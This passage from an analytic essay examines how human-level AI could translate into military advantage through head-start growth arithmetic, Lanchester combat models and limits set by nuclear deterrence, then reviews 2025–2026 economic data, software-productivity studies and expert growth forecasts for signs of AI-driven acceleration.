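A five-year delay could matter a great deal to a government whose rivals don't delay, though it matters little to people waiting for higher incomes. Military power is relative, so it depends more on an economy's lead over its rivals than on its growth rate. Large numbers of human-level AI workers could widen that lead by staffing headquarters, operating machines, speeding up weapons research and multiplying arms factories.

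### Staff, research and factories

Armed forces could add AI staff within months of human-level AI arriving, because that takes only software and chips. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, the Economist's defense editor, divides military AI into intelligence analysis, machines that steer themselves, and decision support, which includes coordinating units in battle. If the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run 10 million AI workers, as Trammell and Korinek estimate, 1% of those chips would give an army 100,000 AI analysts, planners and supply clerks working around the clock.

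Much simpler AI already makes a difference in Ukraine. Joshi reports that an average drone pilot there hits the target perhaps 15% to 20% of the time. When AI steers the last few hundred meters, the rate exceeds 80%, after about half an hour of training. The higher figure seems to come from the firms that build the systems. If it is right, each hit takes about 1.25 drones instead of five to seven, which has the same effect as producing four or five times as many drones.

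Extra staff help less when the problem is a lack of information. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarizes a 2026 report by the research organization RAND, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. RAND expects armies to keep letting local units decide how to carry out orders, because those units know things that headquarters doesn't, however many analysts it has. Cheap decoys can also confuse an opponent with far more computing power.

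Weapons research would speed up unevenly. AI could rewrite guidance software in months, but someone still has to build and test a new aircraft. The US chose the design of its F-35 fighter in 2001, flew the first one in 2006 and declared a squadron ready for combat in 2015. Software problems caused part of that wait, which AI might have shortened. Governments also move faster in wartime. The P-51 Mustang first flew about six months after Britain ordered it in 1940 and was in combat by 1942, though it was a far simpler aircraft.

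Arms production depends most on physical automation. Binder argues that a fully automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon without needing defense workers, so a country with few people could field more firepower than a populous one. Until robots can do factory work, AI can only design the weapons and direct the people who make them.

### What a head start is worth

If two identical economies grow at the same annual rate $g$ and one starts $t$ years earlier, its output is $(1+g)^t$ times the other's.

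| Growth per year | 6 months ahead | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.01 times | 1.06 times | 1.16 times |
| 30% | 1.14 times | 1.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 100% | 1.4 times | 4 times | 32 times |

A country two years ahead of its rival produces 6% more at today's growth rate but, as Binder points out, four times as much if its economy doubles every year. The ratio stays at four if the rival follows the same path two years behind, and widens only if the rival grows more slowly. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its output every year while the others grew by 3%, it would overtake their combined output in about 20 months. At 30% growth a year, it would need nearly five years.

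A rival that starts with more industry can cancel a country's head start. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 and American factories installed 32,200, according to Vision of Humanity. If both countries' robot output doubled every year, that ninefold advantage would equal a head start of more than three years. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

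The lead also gives a much smaller advantage at the beginning. In Binder's model, US energy output takes 4.3 years to double for the first time, so after two years the leader would have at most 1.4 times its rival's energy output.

Weapons take longer still, because armies fight with the stock they have accumulated. Suppose two countries each own ten years' worth of arms production, and each country's arms output doubles every year once it automates. One automates two years before the other, and no weapons wear out.

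| Years since the leader automated | Leader's advantage in output | Leader's advantage in weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 | 4 times | 1.9 times |
| 6 | 4 times | 3.0 times |
| 8 | 4 times | 3.7 times |

The leader could catch up on weapons sooner by spending more of its output on them, but its economy would then grow more slowly. In an economy that can double every year, the resources that go into one missile today could instead be invested to produce four in two years' time. A government would therefore build factories first unless it feared an attack, in which case it would have to buy missiles early.

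### The Second World War as a yardstick

American aircraft production rose sevenfold between 1940 and 1944, or 63% a year. At that rate, a country two years ahead of its rival would have 2.6 times the rival's output. Arms production has therefore already grown, for a few years, about as fast as Binder expects an automated economy to grow.

Much of that growth came from mobilization, which absorbed about two fifths of US output at its peak. Even without economic growth, a country that raised arms production from 3% of its output to 40% would make 13 times as many weapons, which is nearly four doublings. Mobilization also took years. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and reached its peak rate of about one bomber an hour only in 1944.

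For the first several years, then, a government's willingness to mobilize could matter more than its robots. A rival without robots that put 40% of its output into arms could stay ahead of an automated economy that spent 3%, until the automated economy was about 13 times as large as the rival's. But the rival could make that shift into arms only once, while the automated economy could keep doubling.

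### Can numbers beat better weapons?

More weapons are an advantage only if their numbers can make up for any difference in quality. RAND's report uses equations that date from the First World War. If $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of aircraft on each side, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which each aircraft destroys enemy ones, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -bB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -aA.$$

Under the Lanchester square law, $aA^2 - bB^2$ stays constant throughout a battle, where $A$ and $B$ are the two sides' numbers and $a$ and $b$ are their quality. The side with the larger value of quality times the square of its numbers wins. According to ScienceBlog's summary, Germany's Me 262 jet was about nine times as lethal as the P-51, so three times as many P-51s would have been enough to match it. In RAND's modern example, 950 simple drones beat 300 aircraft nine times as good, and about 300 drones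 survive in the model.

The larger force may even be cheaper. RAND estimates that China's crewed J-20 jet costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would. If the 300 better aircraft each cost as much as a J-20, the 950 drones would cost a third less in total.

Under the square law, a force with four times as many aircraft can defeat one whose aircraft are up to 16 times better. This is the most favorable case for mass production, because the law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy. Where forces hide or meet a few at a time, having four times as many aircraft may offset only a fourfold difference in quality.

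In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much better technology can matter. He notes that the US-led coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers but lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000, which he attributes to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If 3,000 tanks on each side had fought by Lanchester's equations, those losses would mean that each coalition tank was nearly 50 times as deadly, and Iraq would have needed seven times as many tanks to break even. (In reality, aircraft and training accounted for much of the coalition's advantage.) An economy that doubled every year would open a sevenfold lead in output over a stagnant rival in about three years, so mass production could in principle overcome even that gap in quality. Aschenbrenner expects the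 leader to have both better technology and greater numbers, with robot factories producing billions of drones.

### Why nuclear weapons limit the advantage

Larger economic output is much less of an advantage against a country whose nuclear weapons would survive a first attack. Fear of retaliation has long made it hard for states to impose their will on nuclear-armed rivals (80,000 Hours interview on AI and deterrence). The political scientist James Fearon develops this argument in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and Fearon doubts that faster growth elsewhere would change that. He compares war between major powers before 1945 to wrestling, in which size and strength decide the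 winner, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer one.

Aschenbrenner thinks that a large enough lead would overcome this too, partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Simple arithmetic seems to support him. If each interceptor had a 50% chance of hitting, independently of the others, firing 17 at each missile would leave less than a 1% chance that any of 1,000 missiles got through. An automated economy could surely build the 17,000 interceptors needed.

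But misses may not be independent. If there were a 5% chance that some new decoy would fool every interceptor, adding interceptors could not bring the risk of a missile getting through below 5%. Fearon adds that nobody can test such a system at full scale, and that an opponent could find ways to deliver a bomb without missiles. His case seems stronger, though countermeasures take time, and a fast-growing leader might briefly get ahead of them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) takes the more worried view. Fearon himself expects that AI could weaken today's nuclear forces enough to set off an expensive and dangerous effort to restore them.

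Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and industrial output could still decide a war against one of them. Fearon accepts that the first armed forces to exploit AI might take territory from such a country, or less important territory from a nuclear-armed one. He guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to cross ground where better sensors can find them.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former US defense official, thinks a government that expected to fall behind would be unlikely to attack first. In the ChinaTalk interview, he says it would have to believe that AGI arrives at a single moment, that second place is worthless, and that it knows what to hit and when. In the head-start arithmetic, a country that automates two years late still ends up with a quarter of the leader's output, which supports his point about second place. That country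 would be at a serious disadvantage but far from powerless, especially if it had nuclear weapons.

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman considers military rivalry the most powerful reason for governments not to slow down. He thinks they might slow down considerably if the great powers could agree on limits that reduced their fear of each other. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the US prioritize resilience and defenses against rivals' AI-enabled forces over winning the race.

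### How quickly would armed forces use it?

Military power depends on how quickly armed forces adopt a new technology, as well as on who invents it first. Horowitz worries that American companies will lead in AI while budget rules and bureaucracy slow the US government's adoption of it, and that China may get the technology later but adopt it faster. If the US had human-level AI two years before China, but its armed forces took three years longer than China's to adopt it, they would start using it a year after China's did.

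Paul Scharre notes in *Four Battlegrounds* that in 1913, a decade after the first flight, armed forces were only beginning to use aircraft, mostly for scouting. By the end of the First World War, the main powers had built more than 100,000. Militaries may therefore adopt new technology slowly in peacetime and much faster once a war shows what works, which would favor whichever country already had the factories.

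RAND's report also describes the change as partly organizational. Armed forces that have spent decades buying small numbers of expensive weapons would have to accept cheap machines and expect to lose many of them. AI workers could write the new plans and manuals, but generals and legislators would still have to approve them.

### Which effects need AI better than people?

Human-level ability is enough to mass-produce arms, plan supplies and do routine intelligence work, and the drone guidance used in Ukraine needs much less. Shulman points out that Japan's economy is much larger than Singapore's mainly because more people do similar work, and he expects military output to grow by duplication in the same way.

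Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's in the 1991 Gulf War, because billions of AI scientists, each smarter than any person, would compress decades of weapons research into a few years. Benjamin Jones's formula suggests that the AI might not need to be smarter than people, since very cheap AI that did half of people's research tasks could make research about eight times as fast. After three years, the leader would be 21 years ahead of a rival that kept to the normal pace. The lead in actual weapons would be much smaller, though, because the formula leaves out the time that tests take, and factories would still have to build the weapons.

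Superhuman ability matters most to the claim that a lead of a few months could be decisive. Aschenbrenner argues that those months might separate human-level AI from far better systems, which could shut down a rival's forces by hacking them. If AI quality were capped at human level, the leader would only have more hackers of human ability. They could still find many software flaws, but the rival could use its own AI programmers to fix them, and RAND expects AI to help defenders by producing software with fewer flaws. The cap matters less for nuclear deterrence, because Fearon intends his argument to hold even against superintelligence.

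## Do current data and forecasts show an acceleration?

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is fast for a rich country, but output rose only about 1.1% over the three months, while an economy growing 30% a year would add 6.8%. Quarterly rates also vary widely. A chart in Brown's *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (2026) shows annual rates of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. The IMF expects world growth to slow from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026.

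### Building data centers and using them

Statisticians count a data center in GDP when a company builds it, whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive. Some recent growth comes from this kind of construction. In dpa-AFX's *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics credits a "rampant AI boom" and expects growth in 2027 to depend increasingly on capital spending.

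The five biggest US spenders on AI infrastructure expected to invest about $755 billion in 2026, $374 billion more than in 2025. That increase equals about 1.2% of the roughly $31 trillion US economy. Part of the money buys imported chips or pays for data centers abroad, which add nothing to US GDP. If half of the increase bought American output, it would account for roughly 0.6 percentage points of growth, before adjusting for price changes. To increase spending by the same amount in 2027, the companies would have to invest over $1.1 trillion. If they invested $755 billion again, their spending would add nothing to growth.

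Productivity is a better sign of whether AI is useful. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour in US business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, because output grew 3.7% while hours barely changed. This figure came out before the upward revision to GDP, so it may also be revised up. Over the whole year, productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

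Productivity, measured as output per hour, has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Growth over the past year was about average for the current business cycle, which began three years before ChatGPT came out. AI may be responsible for some of the recent growth, but the timing suggests that something else started the improvement. Productivity also rises when workers get more equipment or when busy firms get more out of their existing staff.

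### Where the gains in software stop

Programmers took up AI early, and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the effect of using all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

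| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI raised the number of commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues find that this pattern fits an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between the output of each stage and the human effort needed at the next. They also find that the number of new apps on four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps has not. Either the extra apps are poor or customers haven't found them yet. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

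*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 active developers were submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The paper's main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output about 1.5-fold, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI. The gains were much larger in newer code than in code begun before 2022.

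Review became the bottleneck because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It responded by automating review too. By the end, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from 19%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterward, but that measure of quality would miss many defects.

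Both studies support the weak-links argument for AI that does part of a job, but they are much weaker evidence about AI that does all of it, as the earlier formula for workers who move between tasks shows. With σ at 0.25, if AI did half the tasks in unlimited amounts, output would rise 26% if the displaced workers stayed idle and about 150% if they all moved to the remaining tasks. If AI did 95% of tasks and the workers moved, output could rise 54-fold. If AI did every task, the formula would set no limit on output. A σ of 0.25 is therefore consistent with small gains now and very large ones later. How soon AI can do the last steps well matters more than σ. The company's switch to automated review suggests that firms will hand those steps over quickly, perhaps before AI does them well enough.

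The app data suggest a different limit. People have only so many hours to spend on apps, even if programming is fully automated.

### Forecasts, from 0.07 points upward

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that realistic near-term use of AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He judged that most of the tasks AI could affect were either low in value or ones it couldn't yet do reliably. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel also started from estimates of which tasks AI could do, but got 0.5 to 1.3 points, depending on how many of those tasks were profitable to automate and how widely firms adopted AI. They expected the gain to be temporary unless AI also produced new ideas. These figures come from the literature review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

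The estimates differ almost 20-fold, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much work AI will do. Acemoglu's figure covers what firms might do with AI roughly like that of 2024, so it is not a forecast for human-level AI. It would also be very hard to confirm, because a single revision raised the official estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change ten times as large as his estimated effect on annual growth.

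Karger and colleagues ran a survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked respondents to forecast average US growth over two five-year periods, first overall and then assuming rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable at it as a person.

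| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2045–49, overall | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions, though nobody has a record of forecasting growth 20 years ahead. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Even in that scenario, the median economist saw only a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s.

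These answers are hard to reconcile with the growth models, which predict far faster growth once AI can do nearly all work at a competitive price. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists the economists' reasons: the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, aging populations, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centers. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has.

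Slow adoption and long construction times are good reasons to expect ordinary growth before 2030, but weaker ones for the late 2040s, when firms would have had 15 years or more to build and adopt the technology. Economists who still expect 3.5% growth then must believe that some lasting obstacle remains or that the models are wrong. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

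Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts but based their results on only 69 economists and 52 AI specialists. They adjusted the economists' answers for differences in experience and location between those who responded and those invited, but people who spend eight hours on an AI survey may still differ from those who decline.

Researchers who study explosive growth give it much higher odds. Davidson puts them above one third once sufficiently advanced AI exists and above 10% overall. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds by 2100 if there is AI that can broadly replace human labor. All these numbers are judgments rather than model outputs.

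### The interest-rate test

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using financial markets as a check. People who expect to be much richer soon save less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates (rates after subtracting expected inflation). Rearranging the earlier formula for saving gives

$$\text{real interest rate} = \text{impatience} + \eta \times \text{growth of consumption},$$

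where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If investors were confident of explosive growth within the life of a long-term bond, its real yield should already be very high. Fear that AI will kill everyone should have the same effect, since saving for a future nobody will see is pointless.

The test is good at detecting confidence that explosive growth is coming, but it can easily miss a belief that there is a modest chance of it. An example is a bond that makes one payment in 30 years, with η set at 1 and consumption expected to grow 3% a year unless explosive growth of 30% a year starts in ten years.

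| Chance of explosive growth | Rise in the bond's yearly yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.4 points |
| 100% | 15.5 points |

If growth explodes, the bond's payment will be worth almost nothing to its owner, who will by then be very rich. A 10% chance of that lowers the bond's price by about 10%, which is very little when spread over 30 years. Davidson's overall odds would therefore be almost impossible to detect in bond prices.

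US interest rates in late 2026 show nothing like the rise in the bottom row, so investors as a group clearly aren't sure of an explosion. A rise of only a few tenths of a point would be impossible to detect. The Federal Reserve raised its rate in September for the first time in three years, but Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026) links this to inflation, which stood at 3.6% after the war with Iran and tariffs raised prices. The Fed's rate is short-term and not adjusted for inflation, so it is weak evidence about expected growth in the 2030s.

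Long-term real rates also respond to government borrowing and to saving by aging populations. The data center boom can raise rates even if lenders expect ordinary growth, because companies compete for funds to build. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which pushes rates down. Investors could also be wrong, in which case anyone who correctly expected an explosion could profit by betting on higher rates.

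### What to watch

By 2030, GDP growth data would be enough to tell some of the forecasts apart. The economists' overall forecast is 2.5%, while growth passes 6% in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation and reaches 15.4% in the extreme Anthropic scenario. Other measures might show a change sooner.

| Measure | If AI workers start to replace people broadly | If weak links hold growth back |
|---|---|---|
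| Labor share of income | Falls by several points a year | Levels off or recovers as human tasks take more of total spending |
| Output per dollar of capital | Rises severalfold | Changes little |
| Robots in use | Double every year or two, with fewer human hours per robot | Keep growing, but installation and repair still need people |
| Useful research results per dollar | Rise year after year in many fields | Rise in software and mathematics, but little where tests are slow |
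| Pay for tasks AI can't do | Falls toward the cost of an AI worker as those tasks disappear | Rises steeply |
| Long-term real interest rates | Rise by several points | Stay near their usual range |

The Tribune reports that the labor share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The replacement models predict a falling labor share, but this is weak evidence for them so far, because the share can also fall when companies earn unusually high profits, as chipmakers do while chips are scarce. The evidence would be stronger if the share kept falling after chip supplies caught up, especially if output per dollar of capital also rose.

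Robot output could mislead in a similar way, because robot-making is still a small industry. Electricity supply is a more reliable sign. In Binder's model, US energy output grows about 17% a year during the first doubling, so if robots multiplied while the power supply grew only a few percent a year, the industrial explosion he describes would not have started.

Measuring research progress by counting papers or lines of code would repeat the problem in the GitHub data, where the early stages grew many times faster than the finished product. Better measures would be the cost of each approved drug or the improvement in batteries per dollar of research. If progress got cheaper for several years in fields that depend on physical experiments, the case for a technological feedback loop beyond software would be much stronger.
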